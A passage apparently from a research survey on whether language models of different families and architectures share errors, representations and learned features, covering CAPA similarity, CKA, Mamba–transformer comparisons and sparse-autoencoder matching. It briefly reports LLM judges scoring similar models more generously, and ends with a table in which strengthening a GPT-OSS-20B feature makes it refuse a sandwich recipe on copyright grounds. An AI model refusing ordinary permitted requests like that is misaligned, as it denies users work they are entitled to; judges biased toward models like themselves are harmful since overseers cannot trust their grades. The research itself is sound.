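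Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, the similarity score that corrects for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

Weak models may guess at random more often, which scatters their errors over the wrong options. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from misconceptions that are common in the training data, so two models may choose the same wrong answer more often. Faulty answer keys could also raise measured agreement. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 questions and two models answer all 30 correctly, so both are marked wrong for the same answer. If the models are weak, they may also both miss 200 other questions and give the same wrong answer on 40% of them. Their measured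 agreement is then (30 + 80) / 230, or 48%. If two stronger models both miss only 40 other questions and still match on 40% of those, the figure is (30 + 16) / 70, or 66%. The figure rises because the faulty questions make up a larger share of the total, even though the models' real errors are no more alike.

Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the trend.

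Models with more similar errors can fail together less often if they are more accurate. Two models that are each 60% accurate and make errors independently fail together on 16% of questions, while two that are each 90% accurate and share 70% of their errors fail together on only 7%. But a strong second model can still miss many of the questions the first one gets wrong.

Similarity can also bias a model that grades other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model answered more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly (51%, compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another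 company reduces this bias only if that judge makes different mistakes from the models it grades.

### How much a different family helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They read the models' verdicts both from their text and from their internal activity, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

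p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, the share was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Among individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

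Pairing models from different families can lose most of its benefit if the second model is less accurate. Suppose two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the formula, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one of them with a model from another family that has the same error rate and a correlation of 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%.

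*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found even less benefit from mixing families. Errors were not measurably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. If 15 models have independent biases, averaging their estimates should shrink the bias by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. In practice, the bias hardly shrank on three of the four data sets, because the models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

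### A Mamba model among transformers

Goel and colleagues also made the most direct published comparison of a state-space model's mistakes with those of transformers. They compared two models from the Technology Innovation Institute, the state-space model Falcon3 Mamba 7B and the transformer Falcon3 7B, with transformers from Meta and Mistral. The table gives the CAPA scores before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

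| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Before instruction tuning, the two Falcon models were the most similar pair, despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may therefore matter less than training data and fine-tuning.

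However, the other rows suggest that architecture does matter. Falcon Mamba was less similar to Llama and Mistral than the Falcon transformer was, both before and after instruction tuning. The tuned Falcon transformer was more similar to Llama, which shares its architecture, than to Falcon Mamba, which shares its developer. Goel and colleagues attribute the high scores between the tuned transformers to instruction tuning, but Falcon Mamba was also tuned, and its similarity to Llama and Mistral rose by less.

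Part of the difference may come from accuracy. Goel and colleagues chose versions of Llama and Mistral with accuracy within 5% of Falcon Mamba's, but the Falcon transformer was more accurate than Falcon Mamba. In Kim and colleagues' data, the tuned Falcon transformer scored 41% and the tuned Falcon Mamba scored 34%. More accurate models tend to be more similar to each other, so the Falcon transformer might have been closer to Llama and Mistral even if all four models had used the same architecture.

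Confidence also affects the full version of CAPA, which Goel and colleagues used here. Suppose two models always choose the same option on four-option questions and are right half the time. Their CAPA is only 0.04 if each gives its choice a probability of 40% and divides the rest equally, but 0.61 if each gives its choice 85%. Low scores before instruction tuning therefore do not show that the models were nearly independent, and some of the rise afterwards could come from greater confidence. Calculating CAPA from the chosen answers alone would help determine whether it did.

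Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger set of models. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. They suggest this may be because developers used similar instruction data. But the Falcon comparison includes only one state-space model, before and after tuning, so we can't generalize from it to other state-space models.

### Tests that hold the training data fixed

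In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a recurrent RWKV model on the same text in the same order. They repeated this with six random seeds, producing 18 models of 130 to 169 million weights. They then recorded the probability that each model gave to words in ordinary sentences. From the 80th training step onward, the logarithms of these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher between models, whether or not the models shared an architecture.

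Much of this agreement comes from simple patterns that any language model learns. After the earliest training steps, three properties of a word could explain at least half of the variation in a model's predictions: how common the word was, how often it followed the preceding words, and how close it was in meaning to the rest of the sentence. The researchers suspect that the task of predicting the next word shapes this behaviour more than architecture does.

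A correlation of 0.93 still leaves about 14% of the variation unshared, and that part could include the mistakes that matter. The models were also small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The test used single sentences, so it could not have revealed the differences in long-text recall expected from how attention and state-space layers work.

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* uses two much larger models trained on closely matched data, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid. On prose, the hybrid gave the correct next word about 3.9% more probability on average when that word was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and 2.4% more when it was a function word, such as "the" or "of". This advantage nearly disappeared when the text repeated a long earlier passage.

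The study also found that the hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had a certain role and which of two things had a certain property. The transformer was better at predicting the bracket or tag that closes an earlier one. These results fit the theory that recurrent layers help a model keep track of a situation, while attention helps it find something in the text. But they are differences in average performance, so they don't show how often both models fail on the same question.

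The evidence on diffusion models is less direct. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) blended the weight changes from autoregressive and diffusion post-training in a diffusion model. The blend did better than either set of changes alone, and the two kinds of post-training had partly different benefits. This suggests that a diffusion model and an autoregressive model might complement each other, but testing whether they fail together would require comparing separately trained models. Dream's success at Sudoku also suggests that they might complement each other, but its training differed in other ways too.

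### Weighing the explanations

Shared training data is probably the main reason that models from different companies make the same mistakes. Large language models learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions without sharing any weights. This would also explain why choosing models from different families helps so little. Spiro found some support for this in human forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch. Across five topics, the biases in those forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases, which the models may have learned from people's writing. But five topics is a small sample, and the correlation was negative for questions resolved after the launch.

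Faulty questions do not seem to be the main cause of shared mistakes. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit found possible errors in 5.5% of the reference answers, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Ambiguous wording is harder to rule out, because a question with a defensible reference answer can still mislead most models.

The effects of capability and post-training are hard to separate from those of shared data. Stronger models have often trained on more of the same text, and many developers use similar instruction data or train on the outputs of the same teacher models. Models might make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate even if their developers used unrelated data, but the leaderboards contain too few models trained that way to test this.

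Architecture probably has a small effect on answers to short, factual questions compared with the effect of data. The Falcon results are compatible with a moderate effect, but also with none once accuracy is taken into account. Leaderboards are poorly suited to detecting a larger effect because few of their questions require a model to recall details from a long document or to follow many changes.

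### An experiment that could separate the causes

A researcher could train eight models, one for each combination of two architectures, two sets of training data and two random seeds. Good architectures to compare would be a transformer and a purely recurrent model that can follow long series of changes. All eight should have the same size and tokenizer, and the researcher should compare them at points in training where they are equally accurate.

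Eight models form 28 pairs. The table uses invented failure rates to show what the results might look like if each model failed on 20% of the questions.

| What differs, besides the seed | Pairs | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 12% |
| Architecture | 8 | 11% |
| Training data | 8 | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 8 | 7% |

If two models failed independently, they would fail together on 4% of questions. The first row shows how often two models fail together when a developer trains the same design again. In this example, a new architecture lowers the joint failure rate by one percentage point and new data lowers it by four. Hard questions raise the rate in every row, so their effect is hard to mistake for an effect of architecture. In the Littlewood-Miller model, the first row estimates E[θ²] and the second estimates E[θAθB].

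The researcher would do better to draw the two data sets from different kinds of sources, while making sure that both cover the facts in the test. Two halves of a single web crawl would contain the same popular misconceptions, so the experiment would underestimate the effect of data.

To measure the effect of capability, the researcher could save each model at several stages of training and see whether the same pairs make more similar mistakes as they improve. To test post-training, the researcher could train each of the eight models with the same two recipes, starting from that model's base weights each time. If models with the same recipe fail together more often than models with different ones, post-training is part of the cause. The researcher could also train one transformer design with the ordinary objective and with diffusion, which would test the objective without changing the layers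 much.

The researcher should report results for short facts, long documents and long series of changes separately, because averaging them could hide a large benefit on one. As in any test of joint failures, the models should write their own answers, and people should check the answer key wherever most models fail.

The eight training runs would cost about $800,000, by Allen-Zhu's estimate for models with 8 billion weights. Researchers could start more cheaply with the 18 models that Michaelov and colleagues released, which include three architectures and six seeds, but these models are too weak for difficult questions. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are strong enough for a more demanding test, but each has only one full training run, so a difference between their mistakes might be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same design.

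## Whether internal representations converge across architectures

Researchers compare models' representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode their inputs, to find out whether the models have learned the same concepts. So far, transformers and Mamba models seem to match fairly well in which inputs they represent as similar, but less well in how they arrange the inputs overall. Even models with closely matching representations may give different answers.

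### How to compare two networks' internals

Researchers can compare two models by giving both the same inputs and checking whether the same ones have similar representations in each. If each model represents "cat" and "dog" with nearly the same numbers and "truck" with very different ones, the two models group these three words the same way, even if the numbers differ between models. Comparing the models' activity number by number does not work, because one model may represent a word with 2,048 numbers and another with 4,096. Even when two models are the same size, there is no reason for the 17th number to represent the same thing in both.

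Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures agreement on the overall arrangement. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average representation from every item and then makes a table of similarities, in which the entry for items i and j is the dot product of their representations. Both tables have one row and one column per item, so they are the same size even if the models are not. With K and L as the two tables,

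CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums cover all pairs of items. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating all of a model's representations, or making them all twice as large, does not change it.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is more local. For each item, the researcher lists the k closest items in each model, calculates the share that appears on both lists, and averages that share over all items. The score depends only on which items are closest, not on how close they are.

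The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose that three models each represent five words with a single number:

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Cow | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Truck | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Models A and B have a CKA of 0.88, mainly because the truck is far from the animals in both. But no word has the same nearest neighbour in both models. The cat is closest to the dog in A and to the horse in B. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in A and C, yet their CKA is only 0.11, because the truck lies between two pairs of animals in C.

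### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. If the hypothesis is right, a second architecture will add less and less conceptual variety as models improve.

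Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

The overlap itself was small, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their neighbours on this test, where chance would give about 1%. The overlap fell to 0.8% when the neighbours could come from a collection of 15 million pictures. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two models that both worked with pictures, or both with text, lost much less of their overlap as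 the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

### How model size inflates the scores

Larger models can get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. This is partly because wide representations have more room for chance similarities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly shuffling one model's n items as

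√(d_A × d_B) / (n − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the numbers of dimensions that the two models effectively use. With 1,024 items, two models that each use 50 dimensions score about 0.05 by chance, and two that each use 300 score about 0.29. The chance level for ten nearest neighbours is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are.

Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

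To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and each time reran the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), where s is the original score, and negative results count as zero. An original score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29.

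Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed at about 0.85. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

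### Two replies

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison mixes two differences, since the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They tried a global score that ignores distances, which measures the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. After the same correction, this score rose with model size much as the nearest-neighbour score did.

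Agreement fell when You et al. also required the distances to match. Under a moderately strict rule, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score kept 35%. In their view, models converge on which items belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

Shi and colleagues reply that the tree score mostly measures nearest neighbours again, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example with five words, models A and C share three of their four links (cat–dog, horse–cow and cow–truck), all of which join nearest neighbours. They differ only in the link between the two groups, so the tree score is 75% even though the overall arrangements are very different. In the real models, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The models shared the remaining links more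 often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement increased with model size.

They also argue that the correction can remove a real trend. The layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. If the threshold rises faster with model size than the best score does, the corrected score can fall even though the original score rose. The table shows how CKA's correlation with language model size changed in four model families.

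| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA figures each come from only three model sizes, so they could easily be due to chance. But when Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". Their results also cast some doubt on the neighbour trend. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, neighbour overlap had a correlation of 0.84 with model size, but scaling the activity differently before the comparison changed this to −0.92.

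All of these studies find that vision and language models share more neighbours than chance would predict, but the two that tested distances directly found much weaker agreement on distances. The studies disagree about whether the overall arrangement becomes more similar as models grow. This dispute is of limited help in choosing between architectures, because the main comparison varied the type of data and the size of the models but hardly varied the architecture. All 17 of its vision models were vision transformers, and its language models were transformers too.

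### Mamba and transformers

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) varied the architecture by comparing the transformer Pythia with Mamba at 1.4 billion weights, and the transformer Falcon with Falcon Mamba at 7 billion. The models use the same tokenizer, so the researchers could compare them token by token.

Each representation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the transformers, much of the variation between points lies along a single direction, so the cloud of points is long and thin. The points spread much more evenly in the Mamba models. Jamba2, a hybrid, moves between the two shapes because each attention layer stretches the cloud and the Mamba layers after it gradually even it out.

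These shapes made little difference to how much information the models held. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained small networks to compress a layer's activity into fewer numbers and restore it, then put the restored version back into the model. At every level of compression, this changed the predictions of Pythia and Mamba by similar amounts, except in Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive. They also trained simple classifiers to read facts from the activity, such as a person's occupation or a country's official language, and both architectures needed a similar number of dimensions. Removing the directions with the most variation harmed both about equally, so the transformers' dominant direction does not seem to store such facts.

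At similar relative depths, the models also largely agreed on which tokens were neighbours. CKA was 0.52 on general text and 0.78 on facts of a single kind, such as occupations. Some of that gap may come from sample size, since CKA's chance level is higher with fewer items, and each kind of fact supplies far fewer than the 10,000 tokens of general text. Shuffling the items, as Gröger and colleagues did, would measure this effect.

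Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the finished Mamba with versions of Pythia that its developers had saved during training and published. After 5,000 steps, about 4% of the way through training, Pythia's neighbours already matched Mamba's about as well as they matched the finished Pythia's. The overall shape did not settle until about 25% of the way through training.

This early match is a reason to interpret the neighbour score cautiously. A language model still has much to learn after 4% of its training, so if its neighbours already match those of a finished model, the score probably reflects basic patterns of language that any model picks up early. In the experiment by Michaelov and colleagues, the word probabilities of different architectures also became similar early, after 80 steps. A high score can't show that two models share the rarer knowledge they acquire later, where many of their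 mistakes are likely to be.

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of architecture in a small study run on one laptop. Despite the title, four of the five models are transformers, and the fifth is Mamba. They gave each model 160 short texts and checked whether each text had the same nearest neighbour in pairs of models. In the last layer, the neighbours matched for 39% of the texts on average between two transformers, and for 23% between Mamba and a transformer. Chance would give 0.6%. A second set of texts gave 47% and 31%. Three quarters of the way through the networks, the gap almost disappeared.

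The four pairs that included Mamba were the weakest in both sets. One of them was Mamba and Pythia, which were both trained on the Pile, while the transformers came from four developers with different training data. If shared data were all that mattered, Mamba and Pythia should have been among the closest pairs. So architecture probably affects how a model arranges texts just before it produces its output, though one Mamba model is limited evidence. Gabriel and colleagues also averaged activity over all tokens in a text, which may have disadvantaged Mamba.

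Part of the difference may be only in how the models arrange the same information. A linear map can rotate and stretch one model's representations to fit another's. When the researchers fitted such maps, the pairs that included Mamba were no longer the weakest. The most accurate of the 20 maps, between Mamba and a transformer, matched 97% of new texts to the right counterpart among 32 candidates.

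### Hybrids and other recurrent models

Hoang and colleagues measured how many directions the tokens of a single text spread over in each layer of 21 models. On average, the output layer of the six transformers kept 87% of the highest spread reached in any layer. The figure was 55% for the nine state-space and other recurrent models and 56% for the six hybrids. This fits Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's finding that Mamba's activity is more spread out than a transformer's in every layer but the last.

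The averages hide large differences between models of the same type. Among the purely recurrent models, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet kept more than 90%, while Mamba kept about a third. The hybrids ranged from 15% for Falcon-H1 to 83% for Qwen3.5. When Hoang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the recurrent models and hybrids had more diverse outputs than the transformers, so the narrowing is learned and not built into their layers.

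They also tested how well a classifier could use a model's activity at the end of a prompt to locate an answer within it. Each prompt contained 35 key-value pairs followed by a question about one key, and the classifier had to identify where that key's pair had appeared in the list. For pairs in the middle of the list, using the best layer of each model, it was right 88% of the time with transformers, 41% with recurrent models and 98% with hybrids. The low score for recurrent models is consistent with the weak recall that their fixed-size memory should cause.

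A measure of shape is a poor substitute for such a test, as two of the models show. Mamba2 and Mamba2Attn each have 2.7 billion weights and were trained on the same data, but Mamba2Attn also has some attention layers. On this task, the output layers of both kept only 10–12% of their highest diversity, so they look almost the same by that measure. But the classifier located the answer from the output layer 91% of the time with Mamba2Attn and 55% with Mamba2.

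### What a converted diffusion model keeps

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the way a model works remains after it is converted to a diffusion model. They compared Qwen2.5 with Dream, a diffusion model converted from it, and with LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch.

The researchers measured how much each layer changes the direction of a token's representation. In LLaDA, the first 13 or so layers changed it very little, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 from one layer to the next, and most of the change came later. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such stretch of layers, and Dream's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's through the whole network. In both, the activity also changed substantially from each token to the next at every depth, while in LLaDA it did so mainly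 in the later layers.

Dream therefore kept much of the original's way of processing text, even though it is far better at Sudoku than ordinary Qwen models are.

Goel and Garrepalli's team then skipped some of the layers while the models were running. The table shows how much of their original scores the models kept on four maths and coding tests with four layers skipped.

| Model | Share of score kept |
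|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 87–100% |
| Dream, base version | 50–80% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 37–47% |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 18–37% |

The team sees Dream as partly in between Qwen and LLaDA, and takes this as a sign that diffusion training had begun to reorganise it. But this interpretation relies on comparing Dream's base version with an instruction-tuned Qwen. The instruction-tuned Dream did worse than Qwen, so this test gives little reason to think that conversion made Dream more like LLaDA.

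The layer profiles are also indirect evidence about concepts, because they describe how quickly activity changes inside each model, and two models could change at the same pace while representing different things. Applying CKA or nearest neighbours to Dream and Qwen2.5 would compare their representations directly. The contrast with LLaDA cannot be attributed to diffusion alone, because LLaDA comes from another developer and learned from different data.

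### Similar geometry, different answers

Two models may both place Sydney and Canberra close together because they are large Australian cities that often appear in the same articles. The cities' nearest neighbours would then match across the models, even if one model gives Canberra as the capital and the other gives Sydney. The answer depends on what later layers do with the representation, which these scores do not measure. A classifier may also read a fact from a model's activity even though the model never uses that fact. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz acknowledge that their evidence is correlational for this reason.

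Gabriel and colleagues came across the problem when they tried to use a question's position among the representations to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly. Position appeared to predict correctness only because it separated arithmetic questions from factual ones, and Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions but answered 21 of the 24 factual ones correctly. Among the factual questions alone, they found no reliable signal, though with only three wrong answers they could easily have missed one.

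Koepke and colleagues cite research in which models behaved alike although their representations did not match. A low similarity score therefore does not prove that two models will fail on different inputs.

Another limitation of CKA, according to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), is that it can show that Mamba and a transformer have similar overall geometry, but not which words, structures or concepts are responsible. Finding those requires matching individual features, which are directions or units that respond to one recognisable property.

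Shared training data could explain much of the similarity between architectures. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite research that found overlapping data and similar tasks to be the main causes of similar representations. Gabriel and colleagues' result for Mamba and Pythia suggests that data is not the whole explanation, at least in the last layer. The eight-model experiment proposed in the previous section could help separate the effects of data and architecture if researchers also compared the models' representations. They would need two training runs of one design as a baseline. Without it, they can't tell whether the 23% match between Mamba and a transformer is low because of their architectures or typical of any two models that size.

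## Whether different architectures learn the same concepts and algorithms

Researchers find out which concepts two models share by breaking each model's activity into features and looking for matches. In the best such comparison, a small transformer shared nearly as many features with a Mamba model as with a transformer of the same design trained from a different random start. Whether different architectures also use the same algorithms depends on how detailed the comparison is, as a long dispute over how models do simple addition shows.

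### What "the same ontology" would mean

The claim that two models have the same ontology is testable if it means three things:

- **The same features.** For each feature in one model, the other has a feature that is active on the same inputs.
- **The same construction.** Each model builds a feature out of the same simpler ones. For example, both recognise a lithium battery from the product name and the voltage.
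- **The same use.** If a researcher switches the feature off in both models, the same decisions change.

Models can pass one of these tests and fail another. Two parcel programs might both have a category for lithium batteries, while only one uses it to decide which parcels may travel by air. Most published comparisons test only whether the features match.

### How researchers extract and match features

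A single number in a model's activity often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to separate them. It turns the activity x into a much longer list of features and then tries to restore x from them:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

eᵢ and bᵢ determine what feature i responds to, dᵢ is what the feature adds to the restored activity x̂, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimizes the restoration error plus a penalty on active features, |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x), so most features are zero for any given token.

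To match features, researchers run both models on the same text and record how active every feature is at every token. For each feature in one model, they then find the feature in the other whose activations have the highest correlation with its own. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 2 on five tokens. A feature with activations of 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 has a correlation of 1 with it, because the pattern is the same at half the strength. A feature with activations of 0, 0, 2, 0 and 4 is active on the same tokens, but its correlation with the first is 0.69.

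### Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the transformer Pythia-160M with a Mamba model with 130 million weights, both trained on the Pile. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer of both models, then matched features between the models using a million tokens of web text. They also matched features between Pythia and a second Pythia with a different random seed, and between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia.

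| What differs from the original Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders' seed | 0.81 |
| The model's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Mamba) | 0.74 |

Features from two autoencoders trained on the same model fall 0.19 short of a perfect match. Comparing Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different seed widens the shortfall by 0.05, and comparing it with Mamba instead widens it by only another 0.02. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched Mamba about as well as they matched the second Pythia. Judging by these features, replacing Pythia with Mamba adds little more conceptual variety than training Pythia again. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so there were twice as many features to search for a match.

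Wang and colleagues got similar results with a recurrent RWKV model, though the correlations were slightly lower. They also found that matching features tend to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's fourth layer usually matches one around Mamba's eighth.

The features that match best are mostly simple ones, such as a single letter or punctuation mark. More complex features usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features can respond to the same theme with different strengths, as in the example above. This affects the second Pythia too, so it does not explain away the small gap between 0.76 and 0.74. In models this small, few features earned the top rating for complexity, which the researchers reserved for themes such as "feelings of togetherness", so the result is weak evidence about whether large models share abstract concepts such as deception.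 The autoencoders also capture only some of a model's features, and the rare ones they miss could differ more.

### The same circuit, one position later

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the two models do one simple task in the same way. If a text contains "Anna Kovacs" and later "Anna", a language model will usually continue with "Kovacs". Transformers do this with two attention heads. The first records, at the position of "Kovacs", that the previous word was "Anna". The second, at the later "Anna", attends to the position with that record and copies "Kovacs".

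Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers replaced parts of its activity with those from a text with a different second word. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score of the correct word by 8 to 10 points, while doing so in most other layers had little effect. In layer 17, a short convolution combines "Anna" with "Kovacs" and writes the pair into the state, from which the model can retrieve it when "Anna" appears again.

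The two methods are similar, since both store the pair under its first word and look it up later. But Mamba writes the pair into its state one token after "Kovacs". Replacing the layer's input to the state at "Kovacs" had no effect, while replacing it at the next token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. The same delay appeared when the task was to identify which of two people received a gift. The researchers don't know why the delay happens. They judged the similarity of the two circuits by eye.

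### How reliable the features are

Autoencoders trained on the same model can learn quite different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that 30% of the features were shared. Larger autoencoders seem to agree less. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match under another seed fell from 91.8% in autoencoders with 512 features to 54.5% in those with 32,768. These studies used their own criteria for a match, so their figures are not comparable with the correlation of 0.81.

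Features that fail to match may still describe the same information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that autoencoders trained from different random seeds often find the same small subspace of a model's activity but divide it along different axes. Two surveyors could map the same field this way, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. A low match rate between two models is therefore weak evidence that they learned different concepts, unless two autoencoders trained on the same model match much better.

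A plausible description of a feature does not prove much either. The same paper cites research in which autoencoders applied to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, still produced features that seemed interpretable.

### What the 99.98% figure counts

A follow-up from September 2026, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reports that 99.98% of a Mamba model's features align strongly with those of a transformer. It compares one middle layer of Mamba-130M with one of Pythia-70M, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. It measures alignment by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The 99.98% is the share of Mamba features (12,285 of 12,288) that had a similarity above 0.35 with their best match in Pythia.

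A similarity of 0.35 is a low threshold for "strong" alignment. Two features that are each active on 1,000 tokens reach it if they have 519 of those tokens in common. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results, which all lay between 0.234 and 0.412. None of the 12,288 features had a close match, not even those for simple things like punctuation. In the 2024 study, by contrast, more than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature.

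Chance could produce scores like these if the features are active often enough. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens have a similarity of 0.33, while two that are each active on 1% have a similarity of 0.005. Picking the best of 32,768 candidates raises the chance level further. The researchers acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs. They also had no second Pythia model for comparison, and several Mamba features could be matched to the same Pythia feature.

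The paper also argues that Mamba handles rigid formatting differently from Pythia. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words, while the matching Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. But Mamba's autoencoder had 12,288 features and Pythia's had 32,768, so Mamba's may have had to combine several patterns in one feature. The 2024 study is better evidence because it used autoencoders of equal size and measured the effect of changing the random seed.

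### Looking for features that only one model has

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models. It has a single list of features, but each feature has one direction for reconstructing model A's activity and another for model B's. If the two directions have lengths of 0.9 and 0.1, the feature belongs mostly to A. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activity reduces the training error more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves some features for each model and prevents them from contributing to the other's reconstruction.

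They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The table lists the main features that appeared in only one model of a pair.

| Model | Feature | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority |
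| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusing to give a sandwich recipe |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Claiming to be ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers |

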